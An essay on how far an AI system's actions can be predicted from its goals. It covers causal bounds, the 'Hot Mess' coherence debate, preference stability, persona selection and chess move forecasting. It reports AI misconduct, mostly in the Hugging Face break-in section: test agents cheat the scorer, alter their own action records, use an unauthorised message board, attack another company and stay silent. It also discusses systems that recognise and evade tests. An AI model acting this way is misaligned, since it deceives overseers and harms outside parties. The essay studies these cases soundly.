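In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1, and wants as many patients as possible to recover. There are five equally common types of patient, though nobody can see which type a patient is. Blood pressure is at either level 0 or level 1. The AI is grounded in this environment, and then has to treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table gives two models, A and B, that the AI might have in its head:

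| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Recovers without the second drug | Recovers with it, model A | Recovers with it, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | Treatment 1 only | Treatment 1 only | Treatment 1 only |
| 2 | Level 0 | Treatment 1 only | Neither | Treatment 0 only |
| 3 | Level 0 | Treatment 0 only | Treatment 1 only | Treatment 0 only |
| 4 | Level 1 | Both | Both | Both |
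| 5 | Level 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 only | Treatment 0 only |

Without the second drug, 60% of patients recover with treatment 1 and 40% with treatment 0, so the AI prescribes treatment 1. Both models imply exactly these figures. They also make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is already at level 1, but different ones for types 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has seen such patients at level 1. With the second drug, the success rates under model A are 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0. Under model B, they are 40% and 80%. An observer who has watched the AI treat a million patients without the second drug can't tell which treatment it will choose with it.

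The paper's first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when the new environment fixes some variables at known values. The observer can rule out a decision only if the best result the agent could expect from it is below the worst result it could expect from another decision. In the example, the patients who were already at level 1 respond as they did in the record. In the worst case none of the others recover, and in the best case they all do. This gives a range from 0.4 to 1.0 for treatment 1 and from 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0. The ranges overlap, so the observer can rule out neither treatment. The AI's expected advantage from treatment 1 over treatment 0 could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8.

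The width of each range is the share of patients who were not already at level 1, which is 60% here. If 90% of patients had been at level 1, and treatment 1 had cured all of them and treatment 0 half, the ranges would be 0.9 to 1.0 and 0.45 to 0.55. The observer could then rule out treatment 0 and would know that the AI will choose treatment 1, the only other option. Past behaviour is therefore a good guide to what an agent will do in a new environment made up of situations that were already common in the old one.

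Data from more environments help if the agent has also learned from them. Suppose the new patients will have a fixed diet as well as a fixed blood pressure, and only 20% of the old patients happened to have both. Each range is then 0.8 wide. If an earlier trial put everyone on the diet, and 70% of its patients had that blood pressure, the trial gives ranges only 0.3 wide. The observer can use the highest worst case and the lowest best case from all the environments, so an extra environment never makes her forecast less precise.

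The agent mentioned earlier, which knows that something has changed but not how, is at the other extreme, and the observer can't rule out any of its possible decisions. In the medical example, the AI might know only that blood pressure works differently in a new hospital's patients. It could believe that treatment 1 now cures everybody or nobody. If the AI and the observer both know that 90% of the new patients have blood pressure at level 1, the AI's expected advantage from treatment 1 for those patients can't be below −0.55, whereas −1 was possible without that information. The observer still can't rule out either treatment.

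These bounds assume that the observer knows the goal exactly. A trained system may instead have learned a *proxy goal*, one that correlated with the intended goal in training. Suppose the medical AI uses its own criterion for recovery. When the official test shows that a patient has recovered, the AI's criterion gives the same result at least 90% of the time. When the test shows no recovery, the AI might still count the patient as recovered. In the original example with the second drug, the worst case for treatment 1 then falls from 0.4 to 0.36, and the best case for treatment 0 rises from 0.8 to 1.0. The lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 therefore falls from −0.4 to −0.64. Most of this loss comes from patients who fail the official test, because the observer assumed nothing about how the AI counts them. Raising the agreement from 90% to 100% would only improve the bound to −0.6.

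Errors in the agent's beliefs about its old environment also widen the ranges. In one example, letting the agent's probabilities be off by 0.1 in total lowers the minimum advantage of treatment 1 from −0.4 to −0.55. And if the agent notices only large differences in utility, one decision has to beat another by a clear margin before the observer can rule anything out.

Some questions about an agent's motives are harder still. An observer might ask whether the AI believes that choosing treatment 1 harms patients who would have recovered with treatment 0. In the ordinary environment, it harms the patients of type 3, who are 20% of the total. But the observed recovery rates are consistent with the AI believing that it harms any share of patients from 0% to 40%. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves that an observer can infer even less about fairness under one definition, which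 counts a decision as fair if the AI would expect the same utility had the patient belonged to a different group. No amount of behaviour can show that an AI believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are close to fair.

### Is forecasting from goals circular?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to the strategy of predicting an AI's behaviour from its goals. They accept that we can know the next move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, will bring it closer to winning even if we can't predict the move. But they think that finding out an AI's utility function (what it values and how much) already requires predicting what it will do. They consider three views of what a utility function is.

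On one view, a utility function is a summary of behaviour. Saying that rabbits desire carrots means that they tend to eat them. On this view, we would need to know whether an AI tends to hurt people before we could know whether it wants to, so we couldn't use its goals to predict that tendency.

A summary of past behaviour can support a forecast of future behaviour without circularity, because it need not include the behaviour we want to predict. For example, someone who has seen a rabbit eat carrots on fifty days can expect it to eat one tomorrow. But the summary gives no reason to expect the same behaviour in circumstances the rabbit has never met. The bounds in the medical example show how large this weakness can be, even for an agent that pursues a known goal perfectly.

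Another view is that the AI learns its utility function in training. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that has learned to find a red square in a labyrinth. We might think it values reaching the square. Then somebody gives it red paint and it paints the whole floor, because it had learned to value the colour red. They argue that to find out which goal it had learned, we would already need to be able to predict what it would do with the paint.

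But an observer can find out by giving the robot some paint in a test room. Each possible goal implies a different forecast, so the robot's behaviour is evidence for one goal and against the other. Suppose she thinks the two goals are equally likely, and that the robot would have a 90% chance of using the paint if it valued red and a 2% chance if it valued reaching the square. If it leaves the paint alone, the probability that it values reaching the square rises to 91%. The procedure isn't circular, because she didn't have to know beforehand what the robot would do.

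The test has two weaknesses. First, somebody has to think of using paint, and a more capable agent may have learned a goal that nobody has thought of testing for. Second, the agent may recognise the test. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* lists tests in a secure environment as one way to learn an AI's goals, but warns that the AI may become smart enough to get round them. If a robot that values red knows that it will get out only if it leaves the paint alone, it may do so. Both kinds of robot then behave the same way, so the test provides no evidence of which goal a robot has.

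On the last view, engineers write the utility function into the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing such a function would solve the prediction problem, but they call hard-wired functions of the right kind a technological fantasy. Programmers routinely hard-wire such functions into chess programs by writing down what counts as winning. Their claim is much more plausible for systems like language models, which engineers train by reducing an error measure, because an observer can infer little from that measure about what the finished system will pursue.

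Their concession is too generous. Even if the observer could read the medical AI's goal in its code, she couldn't say which treatment it would give to patients on the second drug without also knowing its beliefs. So the objection doesn't show that forecasting from goals is circular, though it is right that an observer needs evidence to establish a goal and may need other evidence too.

### Why stronger agents need more exact forecasts of their goals

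A small error in predicting an agent's goal may not matter while the agent can do little to pursue it, but the LessWrong post argues that the error matters more as the agent becomes more capable. It cites a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, an agent maximising a proxy that covers only some of the things people care about will eventually make people worse off than before. The post concludes that the more intelligent an AI is, the more accurately we need to predict its goal.

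For example, suppose a clinic has one nurse at admissions and four in follow-up care, and the value of its service is the product of the two numbers, 1 × 4 = 4. An AI has learned to maximise only the number at admissions. If it has the authority to move one nurse, it moves her to admissions, and the value rises to 2 × 3 = 6. If it can move all four, it does so, and the value falls to 5 × 0 = 0.

In this example, the observer may not see the error coming, because an AI that wanted to maximise the value of the whole service would also move one nurse to admissions if it could move only one. The two goals lead to different actions only once the AI can move at least three nurses, so the observer can't tell from a weaker AI's behaviour which goal it has. A weaker system's record of good behaviour is therefore poor evidence about which of these goals a stronger version has.

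How precisely an observer needs to know an agent's goal depends on what she wants to predict. Stockfish might prefer a quick checkmate to a slow one, but she can predict that it will beat her without knowing this. The preference matters if she wants to predict how many moves the game will last. She needs the most precision when the agent has many options and a difference in some minor part of its goal could change an outcome she cares about. This is often true of an AI with broad powers, but not of every capable agent.

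The post also claims that an observer can't precisely predict the values of a sufficiently intelligent agent. It applies its argument about world models to the agent's *value function*. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, this function gives the total reward the agent expects from each situation. The function depends on the agent's beliefs, but the agent's goal need not. An observer can know exactly what Deep Blue is trying to achieve without knowing how it rates a given position. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that an observer can't reproduce a stronger agent's evaluations, but it leaves open whether she can know the agent's goal.

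Designers could also try to make mistakes about the goal less harmful. The post mentions AI systems that let people correct them, and systems that stay uncertain about their objective and learn it from people. With the first kind, the clinic's manager could move the nurses back and change the goal before the AI moved the rest. The post argues that each correction still requires somebody to choose a suitable goal, and that designers of the second kind must be able to predict that it will eventually settle on the right objective. This is true, but making several attempts with small consequences is much easier than making one that has to be exactly right.

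### What looking inside could add

An observer who can inspect the system may be able to tell apart explanations that fit its behaviour equally well. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* attributes the uncertainty in its bounds to the observer not knowing the mechanisms that produce the agent's decisions, and shows that even partial knowledge about causes can narrow those bounds. For example, if the observer learns that some measured factor, such as age, accounts for any hidden link between blood pressure and recovery, and that the AI believes this too, the possible range for the AI's preference becomes strictly narrower.

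A stronger fact of this kind would let the observer predict the AI's choice exactly in the medical example. Suppose inspection showed that, according to the AI's model, nothing hidden influences both blood pressure and recovery. The AI would then expect patients whom the second drug brings to level 1 to respond just like patients who were already at level 1. All of the patients already at level 1 recovered with treatment 1 and half recovered with treatment 0, so the AI would choose treatment 1. The observer could predict this without reading the rest of the model or knowing whether the AI was right about hidden influences.

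There is some evidence that researchers can find such beliefs inside trained systems. The same paper cites a 2022 experiment by Li and colleagues in which a model trained on moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board and used it to predict legal moves. That representation is a belief about the present state of a game, which is much simpler than a goal. According to the 2023 LessWrong post, nobody knew how to read a system's goal from its internal processes, and most of the research concerned systems far smaller than the leading ones. It also tentatively suggested that more intelligent systems might be harder to decipher because training had already compressed them.

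Asking the system is easier than inspecting it, but its answers are only more behaviour. It may choose treatment 0 after saying it would choose treatment 1. Inspection could in principle show whether the answer and the choice come from the same model of the patients.

Inspection could also rule out some of Armstrong and Mindermann's odd pairs. A stored table of replies and a program that searches for winning moves might play identically in every recorded game. Finding the search would give an observer a reason to expect good play in a new position, while finding only the table would not. Inspection would not rule out the reversed pair, since "maximise this number" and "minimise its negative" describe the same machinery. That hardly matters to a forecaster, because both descriptions imply the same move even after somebody changes the number or gives the program more time to search.

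## Do present AI systems pursue goals steadily enough?

Forecasting from goals works only if a system pursues the same goal from one occasion to the next. Suppose an engineer gives a coding program the same task thirty times. If the program takes the same shortcut every time, she can expect it to do so again and may be able to infer its goal. If it fails in a different way each time, she can still estimate how often it will fail, but looking for a goal behind the failures may be a waste of time.

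Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common in language models. They did the research in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. The title comes from co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 theory that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour tends to become less coherent and harder to describe with a single goal.

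### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Statisticians split a system's average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

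Suppose three heating controllers are each supposed to set a room to 20 °C:

| Controller | Settings | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 22 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| B | 18 or 22, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| C | 19 or 21, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A and B have the same error but opposite error-incoherence. An observer can predict A's next setting exactly, and might say that A "wants" a warmer room, but she can predict B's next setting no better than by tossing a coin. C is always closer to the target than A, but C's error-incoherence is 100%.

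Error-incoherence is the share of a system's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the system becomes easier to predict. If a system's error falls from 100 to 10 and its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, its variance falls from 50 to 8, and its answers scatter much less.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Hägele and colleagues generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, all released in 2025. There were four kinds of task:

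- multiple-choice tests of science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU);
- SWE-bench, in which a model repairs faults in real software, and each automatic check of the repair counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail;
- questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected;
- an artificial task, in which small models that the researchers had trained themselves imitated a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

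### Longer reasoning and larger models

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by the average length of this reasoning and found that error-incoherence rose with length. It also rose with the number of actions on SWE-bench and the number of steps in the artificial task. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked one question about disconnection.

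Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this pattern. The researchers therefore split the answers to each question into two groups, one with longer reasoning and one with shorter. The group with longer reasoning had much higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions themselves could produce this result. A short argument may be able to make only one or two of the four answers look plausible, while a long one could defend any of them, so anyone who reasoned at length would give more varied answers. The comparison doesn't rule this out, so it is weak evidence about how language models work. This matters less to a forecaster, because under either explanation long reasoning is a sign that the answer will be hard to predict.

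Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. In the artificial task, larger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it over many steps.

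Averaging several answers makes the remaining errors more consistent. The average of E independent answers has 1/E of the variance of a single answer but the same bias. If bias² is 1 and variance is 4, error-incoherence is 80% for a single answer, 50% for an average of four and 20% for an average of sixteen. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the fall in variance with o4-mini, using averages of up to 32 answers. A larger reasoning budget also slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

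An agent acting in the world usually can't average its attempts, since it can't unsend an email and try again. Hägele and colleagues note that variance tends to build up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. Yudkowsky's friend driving to the airport corrects his course, so his passenger can predict where he will end up. An AI system that notices and repairs its own mistakes could likewise take a very different route each time and still reach the same result.

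### Does scattered error mean there is no steady goal?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably be inconsistent and won't come from pursuing any stable goal. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that error-incoherence doesn't measure whether a system pursues a goal. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but the error is tiny, and he sees no reason to conclude that it wouldn't coherently pursue goals contrary to his interests.

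He is right that consistent answers and a steady goal can each occur without the other. A student who badly wants to pass an exam may guess at a question she can't answer, and would guess differently if she took the exam again. Her answers have high variance although her goal never changes. A stopped clock always shows the same time but has no goal.

In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers replied that RobertM's imaginary model would still be much less worrying than one with a large bias. If it pursued a goal it hadn't learned in training, he would expect that goal to differ from one run to the next. This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't follow from the measurements. As the example of the exam student shows, varied answers to science questions could come from a varying goal or from a steady goal and patchy knowledge.

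Bias is similarly ambiguous. In the artificial task, the smaller models stopped making progress because they could no longer follow the path to the lowest point. Their error counts partly as bias, but RobertM points out that they were not aiming for a different point. As with the beginner who keeps losing at chess, a forecaster needs to know whether a system can't reach the target or is pursuing a different one.

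RobertM and the researchers also disagree about how model size affects coherence. RobertM says that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. With the Gemma 3 models, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. The researchers reply that it clearly rose with intelligence in two of their three main comparisons. But one of these was the artificial task, and the other was a survey of people's impressions, in which some people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. Neither tested language models answering real questions, and the evidence from those tests is mixed. It does support the researchers' more modest claim that greater size doesn't consistently reduce error-incoherence.

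The most serious gap concerns systems that hide their goals. RobertM thinks the study assumes that such systems don't exist. The researchers answer that deception would show up as bias, because a deceptive system would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But it would do that only if the test gave it a reason to. A system that planned to steal money might still answer chemistry questions as well as it could, and its mistakes on them would be ordinary ones.

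The researchers accepted part of the criticism. One of them said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured, and that they hadn't studied whether the errors within a single run agree. They also revised their blog post about the study, after conceding that it had overstated what the results implied for superintelligence. *The Hot Mess of AI* now uses "error-incoherence" where an earlier version used "incoherence". Another critique, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that even the narrower measure groups together failures with different causes and remedies.

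Hägele and colleagues acknowledge two important limits. Calculating bias requires knowing the right answer, so on open-ended safety questions they could measure only how much the answers varied. They also believe their tasks involved no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what the designers wanted. They worry that where such a mismatch exists, it would come to cause most of the error as models improve. Those errors are consistent, so they are the ones a forecast from goals is most likely to predict.

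Even a truly incoherent system may be good at achieving its goals. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that the capability an entity brings to an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 100 that applies 30% of it coherently would then bring 30 to the task, while one with a capability of 20 that applies 90% coherently would bring only 18.

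### Do language models have stable preferences?

Another way to look for steady goals is to ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for many pairs of outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. They then looked for a set of utilities that could explain the choices, using the formula

P(the model prefers x to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Here μₓ is the average utility of outcome x, σₓ is how much the utility varies around that average, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x over y 84% of the time when x's average utility is 1 higher, and 98% of the time when it is 2 higher.

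Such utilities cannot fit a model that reliably prefers a holiday to a car, a car to a piano and a piano to a holiday. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles like this became rarer, and the formula fitted better, as models became more capable. Some of the preferences were unintended, such as valuing people's lives differently depending on their country.

These results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues. Choosing between two outcomes takes one step, while repairing software may take hundreds, so a model could rank outcomes stably and still pursue them clumsily. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted their utilities to repeated answers, presenting the two options in both orders. This averages out some of the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure.

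Other researchers have found that models' stated preferences depend on how the question is asked. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave language models a popular political questionnaire. The models gave substantively different answers when they could reply freely instead of having to choose an option, and paraphrasing the questions also changed the answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found similar instability across formats in models' cultural preferences.

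An answer that depends on the wording can still be easy to predict. Suppose a model always chooses a holiday over a car when the question uses the word "prefer", and always chooses the car when it uses "value". If we average over both wordings, the model seems indifferent, but anyone who knows the wording can predict its choice exactly. They still can't infer a general desire for holidays and use it to predict what the model will do when it books a trip.

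### Predicting from a character

Some researchers think the better question is what character a model is playing. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic propose that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text. Later training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. On this view, a forecaster should ask what that assistant would do, much as a reader might predict what a character in a novel will do.

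A character includes habits and scruples that need not serve any one goal. Someone who knows that a clerk is timid can predict that he won't argue with his manager, even without knowing the clerk's goals.

The best evidence for this approach comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model then gave hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a class.

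A forecaster who knew only that the model had the goal of writing insecure code would have no reason to expect hostile remarks about humanity, and that goal fits both versions of the training equally well. The difference in results is explained by the character each version suggests, since a person who secretly sabotages a customer's software is probably malicious, while one who helps with a class is not. But the hostile character appeared in only about a fifth of the answers, so even a forecaster who considered character could give only a probability that an answer would be hostile.

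An AI system's character is an imperfect basis for predicting what it will do. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that a suitable prompt can make a language model act as a different, more goal-directed character. A character may also have conflicting traits. If an assistant is both law-abiding and eager to finish its work, we can't tell from its character what it will do when it can finish only by breaking a rule.

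### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents faced this kind of conflict during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release.

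Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest account of the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They investigated for METR, which evaluates AI systems, together with Redwood Research, and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

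A forecaster who knew only that each agent would try to get a passing score could have predicted a good deal of what the agents did. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness. An agent with an impossible task can pass only by cheating, and most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks.

She could also have predicted that they would want to know how the scoring worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of them. An earlier account in Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers that would let them pass, and either motive fits the goal of passing. The counts are rough because the investigators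 relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to classify the records and had no time to check its work carefully. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

The goal of scoring well also predicts whom the agents would try to deceive. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated reason was always to fool the automatic scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to hide from people, though they couldn't rule out stronger cases. Only three to six agents considered alerting anyone to what was happening, and none did. Reporting other agents would not have improved an agent's own score.

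But she would have been badly wrong about when the agents would stop. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, says that within four hours the agents found a universal cheat that gave them the correct flag for any task. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so they could have submitted it and received a perfect score. Instead, they spent days trying to get round a second check, which the ExploitGym paper described but OpenAI had not implemented. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. As with the medical AI and its two treatments, the goal leads to the wrong forecast if the forecaster doesn't know the agent's beliefs. If she had known that the agents believed the second check was in place, she could have predicted that they would keep looking for a way to fool it.

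She would also have missed how much the agents did for one another. Some ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. One agent still had a very large budget and hesitated before agreeing to end its run early. It wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and giving up that chance would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The expected number of passes would fall by 0.05 for the agent and rise by 3 for the others. An agent that counts every agent's score equally should accept this trade, while one that cares only about its own score should refuse. If agents accept, it is easy to infer afterwards that their goal was for everyone to pass. To predict that they would accept, a forecaster would have needed to know whose scores they counted,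 and she could not have learned this by watching an agent work alone.

A forecast based on the agents' character might have done better on this point. One researcher noted that the agents' training had sometimes included collaborating with other agents. The investigators did not examine whether this explained the behaviour, but a habit of cooperation could carry over to a message board full of requests for help. Such a habit would also be consistent with agents often joining the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them.

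Assuming that the agents would act like conscientious assistants would have led to worse predictions. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. One agent's stated reason for continuing was "task impossible, peers doing it". But another agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. The agent that had proposed the email complied. The goal of scoring well wouldn't have predicted the refusal to take part or the veto.

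Someone could have predicted the message board from past behaviour alone, without considering goals. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised boards since at least May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.

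The break-in also shows that error-incoherence can be misleading when a failure depends on opportunity. Suppose joining the attack counts as 1 and staying out, the right choice, counts as 0. If a share p of the agents joins, the bias² is p², the variance is p(1 − p), and the total error is p. The error-incoherence is therefore 1 − p.

When the attack began, 533 agents were already established on the message board, and over 90% of them joined the attack. If exactly 90% did, their error-incoherence was 10%, so the failure looks highly consistent, although the agents were also influencing one another. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board. If the total was 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of it, and the error-incoherence was 96.5%. On this measure, any rare failure of this kind looks incoherent, however purposeful it is. A forecaster would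 have done better to predict separately that few agents would find the board and that most of those already established there when an attack began would join it.

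## What can weaker forecasters still predict about actions?

The copying argument shows that a weaker player can't predict every move of a stronger one, but it leaves open whether the weaker player can predict nearly all of them. Chess programs are convenient for measuring how close real forecasters come, because a program given less time can serve as a weaker forecaster of the same program given more time.

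### Naming a stronger chess player's move

A chess program searches one *ply* (a move by one side) ahead, then two, then three, until its time runs out, and it picks a move after each round. If we stop the program one ply early, the move it has picked is a weaker player's forecast of what the full search will choose. In the forum discussion *Ponder hit rate of the "Litos" to Rybka 3/4*, Hyatt put the accuracy of this forecast at about 85%, based on tests of his own program Crafty and others. Another participant doubted that one figure could fit every program, and guessed 90% or more for Rybka and less than 80% for Stockfish.

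At 85%, the shallower search chooses a different move about six times in a 40-move game.

Accuracy is lower when one program predicts another. Many chess programs think during the opponent's turn, which programmers call *pondering*. The program guesses the opponent's reply and starts analyzing the position that would follow. The Chessprogramming wiki gives Hyatt's estimate that the guess is right about half the time, whereas a random guess among 35 legal moves would be right about 3% of the time. If the opponent thinks for three minutes, a program that guesses right half the time gains an average of a minute and a half of useful thinking per move, even though it is far from able to predict the whole game.

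Hyatt adds that the guesses improve as the two programs become more alike in design. A forecaster with methods similar to the agent's may therefore predict its actions better than a stronger forecaster with different methods.

We can also use data on human players to estimate how well they could forecast a program. If a player's moves match the program's first choice in some share of positions, she could forecast the program by naming the move she would play herself, and she would be right in the same share.

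In *Chess and Informatics*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2017) examines positions in which Stockfish 7 rated its two best moves exactly equal and a human had played one of them. The program has to list one of the two first, although swapping them wouldn't make it play any worse. In 10,611 such positions, players rated 2600 had chosen the first-listed move 60.22% of the time. Players rated 2000 had chosen it 58.72% of the time. Regan jokingly calls this an "ESP test" because some of the games dated from 1971, decades before Stockfish existed.

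This probably happens because the players prefer the same moves that the program rates higher in its early rounds of search. Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that nearly all programs search in successively deeper rounds and use the ranking from the previous round. A move that was rated above another at first may therefore stay above it in the list when a later round rates them equal. When Stockfish rated the first move higher by 0.01 pawns, the 2600-rated players chose it only 54.78% of the time. In some of these positions, the deeper search had presumably reversed an early ranking that the players still agreed with. If so, the players could predict the program's early rankings better than its later corrections.

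### Positions with one good move

*Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) calls a position *forcing* if only one move prevents a quick defeat or keeps an advantage. Any sufficiently skilled player is likely to find that move, so a forecaster doesn't need to know much about the player to predict it.

Regan's model of move choice shows how the probability depends on the position and the player. Let δ be how much worse a move is than the best one, in pawns. The model gives the move an inferiority of

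z = (δ/s)^c,

where s and c describe the player's skill. If the best move has a probability of p₁, the other move has a probability of p₁ raised to the power e^z. The model sets p₁ so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only two sensible moves and c is 0.5. The probability of the better move is then:

| Player | Better by 0.1 pawns | Better by 0.9 pawns |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker (s = 0.1) | 67% | 89% |
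| Stronger (s = 0.025) | 80% | 99% |

In this model, the stronger player is easier to predict, but the forecaster must know which move is best and by how much. Regan gets these values from strong chess programs. A weaker forecaster can work them out herself only when the difference between moves is obvious.

How predictable an agent is depends partly on the situations it gets into. Regan and colleagues compared the games of chess programs playing alone with those of "freestyle" teams in tournaments from 2005 to 2008. People on these teams consulted programs but chose the moves themselves. The teams steered toward positions with fewer reasonable moves, much as unaided humans do, while the programs kept more good options open.

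The teams were also stronger. Regan and colleagues used the quality of the moves to estimate a rating of 3106 for the teams and 2985 for the programs of the period, although the gap shrinks to 56 points if we ignore the moves after move 60. So the stronger players had chosen positions in which a good move was easier to foresee. An agent that likes to keep its options open is harder to predict than an equally skilled agent that doesn't.

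A stronger forecaster does not always predict better. CSSLab (2020), a research group at the University of Toronto, used the chess engine Stockfish at different search depths to predict human moves. Its accuracy fell as the depth decreased from 15 to 7, then rose as the depth decreased further to 1, so a very weak version of Stockfish predicted people better than a moderately strong one. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) took a more direct approach and trained their Maia models to predict human moves instead of to win. Predicting human chess moves is the reverse of the problem a weak forecaster faces, because people play worse than the best programs. People have also left millions of games to learn from.

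### One language model predicting another

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a language model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They asked the model how it would respond to a given prompt, for example what the second character of its response would be, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two answers. The model had to make its prediction without writing out any reasoning. They then gave it the prompt separately and compared its behaviour with the prediction.

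First they trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also trained other models on the same kind of examples, so that the outsiders had as much data about the target as the target had about itself. The table shows the accuracy on new types of task:

| Target | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (by Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (by GPT-4o) |

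GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it was no better at predicting Llama than Llama was at predicting GPT-4o. This suggests that greater general ability is a poor substitute for being the model that is predicted. It doesn't show that the weaker model is the better forecaster, because the two targets may not be equally hard to predict. More data didn't close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

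Llama's 36.6% accuracy in predicting GPT-4o was probably only a little better than it would have achieved by always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o predicted itself with 32.6% accuracy before it was trained to do so, and untrained models generally did about as well as that simple guess.

An outsider can predict a broad tendency much more accurately. Binder and colleagues also trained models to predict whether Llama would be swayed by hints or by a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?" GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time and Llama itself 74.5%, compared with 50% for always guessing the same answer. An observer can apparently learn from examples whether a model gives in under pressure, but can't reproduce the details that determine the second letter of its next answer.

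No model, including the target itself, could beat the constant guess at predicting the main character's name in a story the target would write, or the length of the target's response. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by briefly simulating its answer, which would work for one word but not for a whole story. They also concede that their method has no practical use for such questions, since one could just run the model.

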